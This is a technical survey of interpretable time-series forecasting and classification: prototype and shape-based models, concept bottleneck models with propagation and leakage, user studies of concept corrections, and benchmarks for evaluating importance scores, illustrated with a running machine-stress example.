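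Peng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *ProtoTS*, also add curves, but theirs are typical patterns such as the electricity demand of a working day or a holiday. Each pattern pᵢ has a hidden vector, and the model computes its distance dᵢ from the hidden vector of the current input. The forecast is

ŷ = Σᵢ wᵢ pᵢ, with wᵢ = exp(−dᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(−dⱼ).

If the distances to the working-day and holiday patterns are 1 and 2, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27. If the patterns' midday demands are 100 and 60, the midday forecast is 89. The model learns these patterns without projecting them onto real days, so they are summaries rather than past cases. People have to name each pattern by looking at when it is active.

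Peng and colleagues compared ProtoTS with N-BEATSx, an extension of N-BEATS that accepts inputs such as weather, and with the Temporal Fusion Transformer (TFT), which displays attention over past time steps. They also tested the explanations on 24 people.

| | ProtoTS | TFT | N-BEATSx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error on synthetic electricity demand | 0.106 | 0.213 | 0.563 |
| Error on electricity prices | 0.218 | 0.302 | 0.304 |
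| Correct answers by users | 77% | 64% | 62% |
| Usability score, out of 100 | 73.4 | 29.7 | 38.7 |

ProtoTS was also more accurate on average than the best models without explanations, whose errors were 0.134 on demand and 0.238 on prices. The user study is weaker evidence because its questions favour a model whose patterns correspond to seasons and holidays. Participants saw a forecast with its explanation and answered questions about the inputs, such as which season the day probably belonged to. They were not asked to predict how the forecast would change on a warmer day. An expert could also use the patterns to improve the model, which is more persuasive evidence. Splitting the Spring Festival pattern in two reduced the squared error on forecasts for that period from 0.099 to 0.090.

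### Describing a forecast by its shape

Kacprzyk and colleagues' model, TIMEVIEW, describes a whole forecast as a sequence of segments. Each segment has one of seven shapes, called motifs: straight lines that rise, fall or stay level, and curves that rise or fall while bending upwards or downwards. The sequence is called the forecast's composition, and the segments meet at the forecast's peaks, troughs and inflection points.

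The model's neural network first maps the inputs, such as a patient's age and drug dose, to coefficients. These combine fixed smooth curves into a cubic spline, a chain of cubic polynomials. The signs of each polynomial's first and second derivatives show whether it rises or falls and which way it bends, so the program can determine the composition exactly.

Suppose the forecast of a tumour's volume over four months is

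y(t) = 5 + t³ − 6t² + dt,

where d is smaller for a stronger dose. At d = 9, the slope is 3(t − 1)(t − 3). The tumour grows for a month, shrinks until month three and then grows again, with an inflection point at month two. If d rises to 12, the slope becomes 3(t − 2)², which is never negative, so the tumour never shrinks. TIMEVIEW's display marks such changes of composition with coloured bands along the range of each input. Within a band, the user can see how a particular point moves, such as the lowest volume.

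On four real datasets, TIMEVIEW's squared errors were 0.13, 0.24, 0.04 and 0.31, compared with 0.09, 0.20, 0.02 and 0.29 for the best black-box model on each. It was more accurate than PySR on three of the four. It also beat SINDy on three, and SINDy failed to converge on the fourth. But TIMEVIEW accepts only inputs that stay fixed, not a history of readings. The network that maps inputs to coefficients is still opaque. The display varies at most two inputs at a time, so a user with ten inputs could easily miss a change that depends on three of them together.

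### Learning behaviour without an equation

In *No Equations Needed*, Kacprzyk and van der Schaar (2025) apply the same idea to dynamical systems. They argue that people mainly want an equation to find out how a system behaves, so a model might as well learn the behaviour directly. Their Semantic ODE takes a starting value, predicts the trajectory's composition and the positions of its key points, and then draws a smooth curve that fits this description. For a population with a carrying capacity of 2.8, the description has three cases, which a biologist would otherwise have to derive from the equation. If the population starts below 1.4, its growth speeds up and then levels off. If it starts between 1.4 and 2.8, its growth only levels off, and if it starts above 2.8, it declines towards 2.8.

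The main example for Semantic ODE is the concentration of a drug in the blood. The model predicted that every curve rises to a peak, falls increasingly fast and then levels off. As the starting value increased, the peak's height rose linearly from 0.6 to 1.3, while its timing hardly changed. The predicted final level was close to zero but not exactly zero, which is biologically wrong, so the researchers set it to zero and retrained the model.

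| Model | Error up to t = 1 | Error after t = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| SINDy, 1 term: x′ = −3.06xt | 0.222 | 0.024 |
| SINDy, 2 terms: x′ = 5.56 − 43.10xt | 0.112 | 0.054 |
| SINDy, up to 15 terms | 0.020 | 77.6 |
| Semantic ODE | 0.016 | 0.033 |
| Semantic ODE, final level set to 0 | 0.018 | 0.015 |

The short equations fitted badly, and the long one failed completely outside the training period. But the comparison puts SINDy at a disadvantage because it received only one of the simulated system's variables. Where a short equation was exactly right, as in population growth with little noise, a version of SINDy had a lower error (0.010) than Semantic ODE (0.015).

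A description of behaviour is also less useful than a correct equation when circumstances change. If a nurse gives a second dose halfway through, a description learned from single doses doesn't apply, but an equation for absorption and clearance still does. Semantic ODE also handles only one variable and cannot represent an oscillation that continues forever, so it cannot model a heartbeat. *Skip the Equations* (Kacprzyk, Piskorz and Van Der Schaar, 2025) extends it to several variables and to fixed patient characteristics, and *Beyond the ATE* (2025) adapts it to treatment effects over dose and time.

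### A machine with one hot spell or five

De Felice and colleagues list prototype methods among those that reveal a model's workings but don't address whether those workings match an expert's reasoning. The example of the engineer's machine shows how much she could learn about thermal stress from each method in this section.

A prototype might show her an earlier machine with similar temperatures that broke down the next day. She may recognise the build-up of stress in that case, but the prototype, like a score map, contains no value for stress.

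A shapelet such as (95, 100) marks a hot spell. Under her rule, a machine that starts with no stress has a stress of 13.05 after one spell of 95, 100 and 85 degrees, and 38.2 after five such spells in a row. The shapelet's distance is 0 in both cases because it reflects only the best match, not how often the pattern occurs. ProtoTSNet has the same limitation unless a prototype is long enough to cover several spells.

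A trend and a seasonal component would describe the temperature but not what the heat does to the metal. If she had recorded stress itself while machines cooled, Semantic ODE could come closer to a dynamic concept. It would describe a curve that falls towards zero and halves about every 6.6 hours, which agrees with her rule. But the model's only input is the starting value, so its forecast would keep falling even if the machine overheated again an hour later.

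## Training a model on experts' concepts

If no prototype or trend component gives the engineer a value for thermal stress, she can train a model to compute one. She labels past hours with their stress, and training penalises the network whenever its stress value differs from hers. De Felice and colleagues argue that deep time series models should generally work this way. They want designers to specify what a model's variables mean during training, because neither highlighted readings nor transparent equations establish what those variables mean to the user.

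They grade existing methods by whether any part of the design makes the model's concepts and mechanisms match the expert's. In explaining the grades, they mostly discuss instantaneous and dynamic concepts together.

| Method family | Concepts, present and future | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Importance scores, counterfactuals | Not aligned, because the results refer to readings and time steps | Not addressed |
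| Surrogate models | No guarantee | No guarantee |
| Explanations written by language models | The expert's words, but with no link to the model's variables | No link to the model's reasoning |
| Reading hidden states | Any match is incidental | No guarantee |
| Attention weights | Nothing enforces a match | Not a reliable account of the reasoning |
| Linearised dynamics | Coordinates usually have no meaning | Simple, and able to obey known constraints |
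| Prototypes | The user must work out why two cases are similar | Not addressed |
| Built-in physics, symbolic equations | Aligned only if the inputs already are the expert's concepts | Aligned if the laws are well specified |
| Trends, shapelets, motifs | Explicit but generic concepts | The prediction is an explicit combination of them |

These grades reflect what a method guarantees, so a method with a low grade can still do well in practice. The switching model of mouse behaviour, for example, found states that an expert recognised, although its design didn't require it to. Training on labels doesn't provide a full guarantee either. It penalises mismatches only on the labelled hours, so the network may still compute stress wrongly on a new machine.

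### Concepts between input and output

A concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, predicts in two steps. An encoder estimates named concepts c from the input x, and a predictor computes the output y from the concepts alone:

P(y, c | x) = P(y | c) · P(c | x).

In the earlier example of the bird photograph, "black wings" is a concept and the species is the output. A user can correct a concept the model got wrong and see how the prediction changes.

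De Felice and colleagues extend this to time series. Their template has an encoder, a propagation step and a decoder, and they replace its hidden states with named concepts. The decoder is unnecessary if the output is already a concept. A propagation rule can link a concept to its own past or to other concepts. The designer restricts the rule's form, for example so that more stress never leads to less wear.

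Their sketch for the machine has three concepts: overheating, thermal stress and wear. A threshold detects overheating, and a network estimates the current stress from past temperatures. One rule computes the next stress from the current stress, another computes wear from stress, and a weighted sum of all three concepts predicts failure. The stress rule is too simple for the running example. In the four-hour table, stress stays at 0 in the first hour but rises from 0 to 5 in the second, and no function of stress alone can give both results. The engineer would have to add the excess over 90 degrees as another concept that feeds into stress.

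The training loss has three parts:

L = α L_task + β L_concept + γ L_prop.

The first term penalises wrong failure predictions, the second penalises errors in the encoder's concepts, and the third penalises errors in the propagated concepts at later time steps. De Felice and colleagues warn that without the third term, concepts can drift even if the model estimates them accurately at each step.

Suppose the machine fails whenever its stress in the next hour exceeds 12. Without the third term, the propagation rule could output double the correct stress, and the decoder could learn a threshold of 24 to compensate. Every one-hour failure prediction would still be right. But if the engineer runs the model three hours ahead from a stress of 14.5, the rule is applied to its own output each hour, so the doubling compounds. With the machine cool, the true stress falls to 10.6 while the model's rises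 to 84.6, so the model wrongly predicts failure.

### One correction, many later values

Propagation also lets a single correction change all later values. Suppose the sensor sticks at 90 degrees during the hour when the machine reaches 100. The model then computes a stress of 4.5 instead of 14.5. If the engineer notices and enters 14.5, the forecasts for the next three cool hours change from 4.1, 3.6 and 3.3 to 13.1, 11.7 and 10.6. If the model instead estimated stress from scratch each hour, it would keep using the faulty reading, and the engineer would have to correct it repeatedly. A mistaken correction also carries forward. Its effect shrinks by a tenth each hour in this example, but it might never fade under a rule for irreversible damage.

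De Felice and colleagues did not build this model, but De Felice co-wrote a paper on the closest working system, which forecasts activities in videos. *Intervenable Concept Dynamics for Video Activity Forecasting* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) presents TRACE-CBM, a model that divides a video into windows and scores each one by how well it matches short phrases, which serve as its concepts. The model predicts each concept's next value from its previous value and a small number of related concepts, then uses these predictions to predict the following window. The same linear classifier identifies the activity whether the concept values are observed or predicted.

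Knab and colleagues report that editing concepts corrected some of the wrong forecasts without harming the correct ones, and that accuracy stayed close to that of comparable black-box forecasters. Their loss compares predicted concepts with the scores of later windows, so it includes a form of the propagation term. However, another neural network produces those scores, not an expert. The rules have to be sparse but don't have to agree with expert knowledge of the activity. This work therefore doesn't test constrained rules for sensor data, the central part of the blueprint.

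### A transformer layer with assigned parts

In *Enforcing Interpretability using Concept Bottleneck Transformer Layers for Time Series*, van Sprang, Acar and Zuidema (2026) train one layer of Autoformer, a transformer forecaster, to resemble chosen concepts. They train one part of the layer to match the output of a simple linear forecaster and another to match the hour of the day, and leave a third unconstrained. They also remove the connection that normally lets information bypass the layer, so all information has to pass through these parts.

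They measure resemblance by centred kernel alignment, or CKA. If the rows of X are the hidden states at different time steps and the rows of Y are the concept's values at the same steps, then

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1 and ignores scaling and rotation. For a single variable with its average subtracted, it is the squared correlation. A hidden value that is always twice the thermal stress would therefore score 1, although it would fail the definition of alignment unless someone also supplied the conversion.

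On electricity data, the part assigned to the linear forecaster scored 0.80 and the part assigned to the hour of the day scored 0.99. No part of an ordinary Autoformer scored above 0.39 for either. The table gives squared forecast errors for five of the six real datasets.

| Data | With concept layer | Without concept layer | Linear forecaster alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity use | 0.207 | 0.280 | 0.497 |
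| Weather | 0.271 | 0.269 | 0.006 |
| Influenza-like illness | 3.661 | 3.405 | 1.027 |
| Exchange rates | 0.155 | 0.152 | 0.082 |
| Electricity transformers | 0.174 | 0.155 | 0.034 |

On electricity use, the error of the model without the concept layer varied greatly between training runs. The published error for Autoformer on this dataset is 0.201. On the other datasets, the concept layer raised the error by 1 to 12%. These increases are small, but the linear forecaster did much better than either transformer on four of the five. Its error on weather is so low that it may have been measured on a different task.

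Van Sprang and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the hour concept. They shifted the time stamps by up to 23 hours, which made the forecasts worse. Replacing only the hour part of the layer with its values from the correct time stamps restored almost all of the original accuracy. This is stronger evidence than a similarity score because it shows that the hour affects the forecast through the part assigned to it. But the model receives the hour as an input, and the linear forecaster was ready before training began. The experiment shows that designers can decide where a network stores such information, but it is harder to make a network learn an abstract quantity like thermal stress and keep its meaning over several steps.

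### Accuracy through a bypass

De Felice and colleagues think people exaggerate the conflict between accuracy and interpretability. They point out that concept models have matched the accuracy of black-box models on images, and that a residual path, which lets unnamed information bypass the concepts, can recover accuracy lost to an incomplete concept set. *ConceptTS* (Jiang, Chen and Liu, 2026) measured how much a forecaster relies on such a path.

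ConceptTS forecasts fine-particle pollution in Beijing. A language model proposes concepts such as "is the sub-window cold?" and writes a short program to label each one. The forecaster learns to estimate these concepts and predicts pollution from them. Other information can reach the prediction through a small bypass, but a penalty discourages its use. Errors in the table are in micrograms per cubic metre.

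| Penalty on the bypass | Error of full model | Error using concepts only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 12.71 | 33.07 |
| 0.1 | 13.65 | 18.75 |
| 1.0 | 15.35 | 15.43 |

With the weakest penalty, ConceptTS was almost as accurate as the best black-box model, whose error was 12.34, but it relied heavily on information outside the named concepts. When its forecasts came almost entirely from concepts, the error was 21% higher. The bypass therefore recovered accuracy but made the model less interpretable. De Felice and colleagues acknowledge that controlling such bypasses in time series models is an open problem.

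A bypass can also be easy to overlook. Jiang and colleagues found that ProtoTS, the forecaster that combines typical daily patterns, also uses a separate network to rescale each pattern. On their data, the weights shown to the user were nearly equal for every input, and most of the information passed through the rescaling. The weights would then explain little of the forecast, even though people found them easy to use.

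The errors in the table come from a setting where ConceptTS receives the future weather and the future levels of other pollutants. When it received only past data, its error at the same station was 55.59, close to that of the other models. The concepts for the forecast period describe inputs the model already has in the first setting, while the concepts in the second describe the past. ConceptTS therefore never has to forecast a concept, so neither setting tests the propagation step.

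### Leakage

Jiang and colleagues then disabled the bypass and replaced the estimated concepts with other values. Using inverted true labels raised the error from 15.4 to 99.7, so the forecaster clearly relies on its concepts. But using the true labels also raised the error, to 23.3. The researchers suggest that the estimates convey degrees, such as very cold or slightly cold, which a yes-or-no label leaves out.

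This is a case of leakage, in which a concept's representation carries information that the concept itself does not contain. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines leakage about the prediction task as

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y),

where C is the true concept, Ĉ the model's representation of it, Y the correct output, and I the mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. Leakage about other concepts has a similar definition.

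For example, a model might give overheating a probability of 0.90 when the machine is hot and 0.99 when it is hot and has a worn bearing. The engineer sees "overheating" in both cases, but the decoder can respond differently to the two values. If she confirms the overheating by setting the value to 1, she also unknowingly signals to the decoder that the bearing is worn. In a model with propagation, this false information can also affect the following hours.

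According to *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025), poor results after correcting a model's concepts always indicate leakage, but good results do not rule it out. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues estimate leakage directly in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025), though they validated their measure mainly on synthetic data. Training can also limit how much information the concepts carry. With such a limit, the image classifiers in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) became steadily more accurate as the researchers corrected more concepts.

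Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is useful, because real concept sets are usually incomplete. A model that can use only its named concepts will have trouble recognising reptiles if it lacks the concept "scales", and it cannot predict failures caused by vibration if its concepts cover only heat. Espinosa Zarlenga proposes allowing leakage but training the model to predict well when all its concepts have their true values. ConceptTS would be a good candidate for this, since true labels made its forecasts worse. The approach suits an engineer who mainly wants corrections to work. It is less useful if she wants to know why the model predicted a failure, because the leaked information still has no name.

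### Who supplies the labels?

Expert labels are expensive, especially if every time step needs one. *Interpretable Prognostics with Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) predicts the remaining life of jet engines from concepts that record which components are faulty. The paper notes that the exact degradation of a working engine is unknown because nobody monitors it continuously. Similarly, the engineer can calculate stress from temperature, but she may have to stop the machine and open it to label wear.

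De Felice and colleagues suggest labelling only every few time steps, using logical relations between concepts, or asking language models for labels. ConceptTS shows that labels from a language model can work without manual labelling. However, the language model set the thresholds that define these labels after reading a summary of the data, so matching them doesn't show that a model agrees with an expert. ConceptTS was worst at learning concepts that depend on shape, such as a steady rise or fall, which include many dynamic concepts.

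Abeywickrama, Eldele and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series*, do without concept labels altogether. Their system, ConceptTime, first trains a network to predict a mean μ and a variance σ² for the next reading. For a single variable, the surprise at each step is

s = ½ [ log σ² + (x − μ)² / σ² ],

which is high when the network was confident and wrong. ConceptTime cuts the series where surprise is high, describes each segment by how it compared with the predictions, and groups the segments into 8, 16 or 32 concepts. A small classifier then uses the sequence of concepts. A flat stretch after a quiet period and a flat stretch after a spike can belong to different concepts, because only the second is surprising.

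With 1% of the labels for the final task, ConceptTime detected epileptic seizures with about 98% accuracy, compared with 95.1% for InceptionTime, a standard deep classifier. On movement data, describing segments by the predictions gave 87.7% accuracy, compared with 42.7% for describing them only by their raw shape. ConceptTime can also decline to classify a series whose segments are far from every known concept, which helps when the concept set is incomplete. But people have to name the groups afterwards, as they do with the features of a sparse autoencoder, and an expert may have no word for some of them.

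Some recent clinical models use medical knowledge without requiring predictions to pass through labelled concepts. Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *IECG*, derive approximate maps of abnormal regions from established rules for reading heart recordings, and train the model's attention to follow these maps. Jafari, Zamanifar and Farhadi (2026), in *TA-RNN-Medical-Hybrid*, represent diseases with a standard medical vocabulary when predicting deaths in intensive care. *Controllable Sequence Editing for Biological and Clinical Trajectories* (2025) predicts a patient's later state through concepts that it learns without expert labels. It sends the treatment through these concepts because they would encode only the passage of time if the treatment went directly to the decoder.

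Experts can also disagree. Suppose one engineer counts heat above 90 degrees and another counts only heat above 95. After the four hours in the earlier table, the first calculates a stress of 13.05 and the second 4.5. A network trained with squared error on equal numbers of labels from each will learn a value near 8.8, which matches neither engineer's calculation. Training a separate output for each engineer would at least keep the disagreement visible.

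If both are wrong, as in the earlier case where temperature swings cause the cracks, a bypass could hide the mistake by letting the model still predict failures well. Comparing the model's accuracy with and without the bypass, as Jiang and colleagues did, would show that the concepts contribute little.

### Whether people make good corrections

Researchers usually test corrections by giving the model the true concept values, but real users don't always know these or bother to enter them. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, ran two controlled studies with 705 people. One group classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent, and the other told apart two species of sparrow. The models' predictions were right 80% of the time, and the table shows how often the participants were right.

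| Help from the model | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Prediction only | 81% | 79% |
| Prediction and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Prediction and concepts that users can change | 83% | 83% |

Overall, neither form of concept help was significantly better than the prediction alone. But when the email model was wrong, people who saw its concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only its prediction. About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. Among the rest, accuracy on sparrows was 86%, significantly above the 79% for the prediction alone. The people who changed concepts may have been more motivated, although leaving out those who didn't made no difference in the email study.

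Most of the concepts people changed had been wrong. In the sparrow study, they changed only 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the correct ones. Those who used the feature were less likely to agree that the system could outperform a novice, possibly because they had noticed its mistakes.

An earlier study, *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025), found that more accurate concepts don't always lead to better predictions. It tested 12 people with expertise in dermatology on skin images and 104 lay people on blackjack. Blackjack players agreed with the model on 86.7% of the moves where they had changed concepts, compared with 77.1% of the others, but changing concepts did not significantly improve their play. In most groups the changes made the concepts more accurate but mostly did not improve the model's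 own answers. Furby and colleagues conclude that the model and the participants gave the concepts different weights. The skin study was too small to show whether changing concepts helped.

Neither study used time series or asked people to predict what the model would do. Bogani and colleagues found the clearest benefit in the sparrow study, where people could see whether a bird had a striped chest. An engineer can likewise check for overheating with a thermometer, but she cannot see thermal stress. To correct the model's estimate of it, she would need a better record of past temperatures than the model has, or a measurement of the metal itself.

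## Do importance scores find the parts of a series that matter?

The heart monitor used earlier to compare importance scores had a one-line rule, so anyone could check each score against it. Nobody can write down such a rule for a trained network, so researchers use two indirect tests. In one, they remove the readings with the highest scores and measure how much the prediction changes. In the other, they add a feature at a known place in artificial series and check whether the readings there get high scores. Both tests rest on assumptions that can fail, and they can give different answers about which explanations are good.

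### Removing the readings with high scores

A deletion test replaces readings one at a time, from the highest importance score to the lowest, and records the prediction after each step. If the ranking is good, the prediction should change faster than when the readings are replaced in random order. An insertion test starts with every reading replaced and restores the top-ranked ones first.

Kechyn ran the deletion and insertion tests on a forecaster of grocery sales, using 30 series drawn at random from 174,685. The average gap between the ranked and random curves was 0.22 for deletion and 0.27 for insertion, and both gaps are unlikely to be due to chance. But the gaps varied a lot between series, with standard deviations of 0.24 for deletion and 0.44 for insertion. If the gaps follow a bell curve, the ranking did worse than random order on nearly a fifth of the series in the deletion test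 and over a quarter in the insertion test. The results are therefore better evidence that the method works in general than that any single explanation is right.

Removal tests assume that replacing a reading only removes its information, but a network may change its prediction because the altered series looks unlike anything in its training data. In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed also removing the highest-scoring readings from the training data and training a new network on the result. In *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification* (2022), Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues object that the new network may rely on different readings from the old one. They instead replace up to 80% of each training series with noise, in short blocks, so that the network has trained on damaged series before the test begins. This works only for networks trained this way,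 so it cannot test a forecaster that is already in use.

The test can also have the same flaw as the scores. Kim and Park replaced readings with average values both to compute their scores and to test them. If an average value hides an important reading, the scores and the test will both miss it. When they tried zeros and noise instead on one dataset, their method's result fell by less than 5%.

Redundant readings cause another problem. Suppose a model predicts failure if any hour was above 90 degrees, and the machine's hourly temperatures are 80, 95, 100 and 85. Removing either the 95 or the 100 alone doesn't change the prediction, because the other is still above 90. So even if a ranking correctly puts these two readings first, removing readings in that order has no effect until both are gone.

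### Planting a feature

Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, built 70 artificial datasets in which they knew where the informative readings were. Each series had 50 variables and 50 time steps. In a typical dataset, they added 1 to a block of readings for one class and subtracted 1 for the other. They trained several kinds of network and reported results for those with over 95% accuracy. They measured precision, the share of the readings highlighted by the importance scores that lay inside the block, and recall, the share of the block that was highlighted.

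The methods usually found the right time steps but highlighted nearly every variable at those steps. Ismail and colleagues improved the scores by assessing time steps and variables separately. Their procedure first masks all variables at one time step and measures how much the score map changes. At the steps where the map changes most, the procedure masks one variable at a time, then multiplies the result for the time step by the result for the variable. For gradients on a convolutional network, this raised a combined measure of precision and recall from 0.331 to 0.399 when the block stayed in the middle, and from 0.225 to 0.335 when it moved.

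They also ran a removal test, replacing readings with new draws from the known background. In most cases, the methods whose removals reduced accuracy fastest had the lowest precision and recall.

The planted-feature test assumes that the network learned the planted feature and, as Turbé and colleagues point out, that it uses all of the feature and nothing else. The second assumption is doubtful for the larger blocks, which fill more than 35% of the 2,500 readings. If the background is independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, the average of any nine readings in the block identifies the class 99.9% of the time. A network might use only those nine, and an explanation that correctly highlighted them would have a recall of about 1%.

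Such data may not require a network to learn anything about time either. *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series Classification* (2023) found that a linear classifier reached perfect accuracy on three commonly used synthetic datasets, and recommended against using them. Turbé and colleagues designed a harder task. In a version described in *Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods* (2024), each series contains two short bursts of fast oscillation with frequencies between 10 and 50, and the class depends on whether the two frequencies add up to more than 60. Even here, a network can sometimes almost ignore one burst. If the other has a frequency of 45, the sum exceeds 60 for seven-eighths of the first burst's possible frequencies.

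Turbé and colleagues then ran a removal test on networks trained with noise. The table shows how quickly the networks' confidence fell as the researchers removed the top-ranked readings. Higher values indicate better rankings.

| Method | Recurrent network, synthetic | Convolutional network, synthetic | Transformer, synthetic | Transformer, heart recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value sampling | 0.554 | 0.757 | 0.943 | 0.619 |
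| Integrated gradients | 0.480 | 0.659 | 0.929 | 0.581 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.291 | 0.335 | 0.362 | 0.150 |
| Random order | 0.302 | 0.312 | 0.407 | 0.156 |

Shapley value sampling was best or joint best in eight of nine combinations of network and dataset. KernelSHAP was within 0.05 of random order in all nine, even though it estimates the same kind of quantity. It probably had too few model runs for so many readings, so a poor score map can come from a rough approximation rather than a bad definition of importance.

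The scores also ranked readings more reliably than they measured how much each one contributed. A reading with a score of 0.1 out of a total of 1 did not necessarily account for a tenth of the prediction. A benchmark with planted features cannot test this if it marks each reading only as inside or outside the feature. In the four-hour table for the engineer's machine, hour 2 contributes 4.05 of the final stress of 13.05 and hour 3 contributes 9, but both hours would count as equally important in such a benchmark.

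### When the tests disagree

*Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (Baer, Grau and colleagues, 2025) applied both tests to the same explanations. Each series had 150 steps of noise and one planted feature: a level shift, a pulse, a sine wave or a trend. The two classes differed only in the feature's height (1 or 2) or only in its length (30 or 60 steps), which gave eight datasets.

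For the removal test, they computed

DS = average of (p_low − p_high),

where p_low is the network's confidence after removing the lowest-ranked readings first, and p_high is its confidence after removing the same number of the highest-ranked ones. For the planted-feature test, they used the area A under the curve of precision against recall, corrected for chance:

A′ = (A − s) / (1 − s),

where s is the share of the series that the feature fills.

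The planted-feature test gave better marks to explanations of the class with the taller or longer feature on seven of the eight datasets. The removal test gave better marks to explanations of the other class on six of the eight. In one case, the importance scores were based on how a network's output changed when parts of a sine wave were replaced. The planted-feature mark was 0.31 for the weak wave and 0.68 for the strong one, while the removal mark was 0.56 for the weak wave and 0.23 for the strong one. Across datasets and classes, the average correlation between the two marks ranged from −0.18 to 0.29.

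Baer and colleagues conclude that removal measures which readings the model is sensitive to, and these may not be where the feature was planted. Neither mark is necessarily wrong, because nobody knows which readings these networks used. For example, a network can recognise a level shift from the jumps at its two ends. An explanation that highlights only those two readings would cover 2 of the 30 planted steps, even if it described the network correctly. The study covered only single-variable series, two network designs and three scoring methods, and none of the methods was specific to time series.

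Baer (2026) presents *xaitimesynth*, a software package that generates such series, records where each feature lies, and measures how well the scores match those locations. Researchers no longer have to write a generator for every study, but the package cannot establish what a network learned. Baer warns that the generator may accidentally create other differences between the classes, which a network can use as a shortcut.

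Standardising a series, which means subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, can create such a shortcut. Take a level shift of height 2 in a series of 150 steps. Standardising moves the average background reading to −0.57 if the shift lasts 60 steps, but only to −0.31 if it lasts 30. The background alone is then enough to identify the class almost every time, although the benchmark counts every background reading as unimportant. Baer and colleagues standardised their series, and explanations of the longer level shift scored close to chance on the planted-feature test. They attribute the low scores on level shifts to the methods' focus on the jumps, but the shifted background may have contributed.

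The choice of planted pattern can also favour a method. Kim and Park's method scores groups of variables over stretches of time, and they tested it on synthetic data with planted patterns that had the same kind of structure. The overlap between its highlighted readings and the planted ones averaged 0.40, against 0.32 for the next best method, but they acknowledge that the similar structure may have helped. TSHAP, a competing method, had an overlap of only 0.09 on the synthetic data, yet it came close to their method in a deletion test on electricity-transformer data, with 24.4 against 26.5.

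### Three models with known formulas

If researchers write the model themselves, they know exactly what it computes. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* does this with forecasts based on two successive readings. In the first scenario, x₂ = δx₁ + noise, and the models are

f₁ = βx₂ and f₂ = βx₂ + γx₁.

The second scenario is the earlier example in which x₂ = δx₁ exactly. It compares f₁ with

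f₃ = βx₂ + γ(x₂ − δx₁),

which always gives the same forecast as f₁ on data from this scenario. The paper therefore requires x₁ to have a score of 0 in f₁ and f₃, and a positive score in f₂. The table gives the scores for x₁. ShapTime and TS-MULE are two further methods adapted to time series.

| Method | f₁ | f₂ | f₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required by the paper | 0 | above 0 | 0 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
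| TimeSHAP | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| ShapTime | 1.27 | 1.60 | 1.80 |
| TS-MULE | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Gradient | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| FIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| WinIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Dynamask | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

Some of these errors are clear. ShapTime gives x₁ a large score in f₁, whose formula does not contain x₁. FIT and WinIT give x₁ a score of 0 in f₂, where changing x₁ changes the forecast. Whether other scores count as errors depends on the cut-off. The paper counts TS-MULE's score of 0.01 for f₁ as a failure and Dynamask's score of 0.01 for f₂ as a success, but a cut-off of 0.02 would reverse both.

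The paper's mathematical claims have uneven support. Its first proposition is that KernelSHAP, TimeSHAP, ShapTime and TS-MULE each fail in at least one scenario. The paper introduces this as a conjecture and then treats the scores as the proof. One clear failure shows that a method can go wrong, but not how often. The paper also offers a table as proof of its second proposition, that gradient methods fail on f₃, but this follows from calculus because the derivative of f₃ with respect to x₁ is −γδ, which is not 0.

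An appendix contains a proper derivation, but for a different score:

Φ = average of | E[f | x₁] − E[f] |,

which measures how much knowing x₁ alone changes the expected forecast. If m is the average distance of x₁ from its mean, Φ equals |βδ|m for f₁ and |βδ + γ|m for f₂. The two are equal when γ = −2βδ, so Φ cannot always tell the models apart. The paper extends this conclusion to SHAP without deriving it, and the table contradicts the extension, since Φ is positive for f₁ but KernelSHAP's score is 0.00.

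According to another theorem, SHAP does not in general recover a model's dependencies. The proof is only a sketch, in which both versions of SHAP give x₁ a nonzero score in f₁. This is true of the conditional version, which fills in a missing reading with values that are likely given the known ones. If the readings average 0, that version gives x₁ a score of ½βδx₁. The other version does not use the link between the readings and gives x₁ a score of 0. The sketch is therefore wrong about this version, but the theorem can still hold because of the conditional one.

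The nonzero scores for f₃ are misleading about normal operation but useful to someone worried about sensor faults. For example, let β = 1 and γ = δ = 0.5. When x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, both f₁ and f₃ forecast 1. If a fault changes the recorded x₁ to 0, f₁ still forecasts 1 but f₃ forecasts 1.5.

By the paper's own criterion, an input should get a score of 0 if it makes no difference to the forecast once the other inputs are known. When x₂ = δx₁ exactly, neither input makes a difference once the other is known, so both would get 0 even though the forecast changes whenever the series does. Nobody could tell from real series alone whether a model computes βx₂ or βδx₁.

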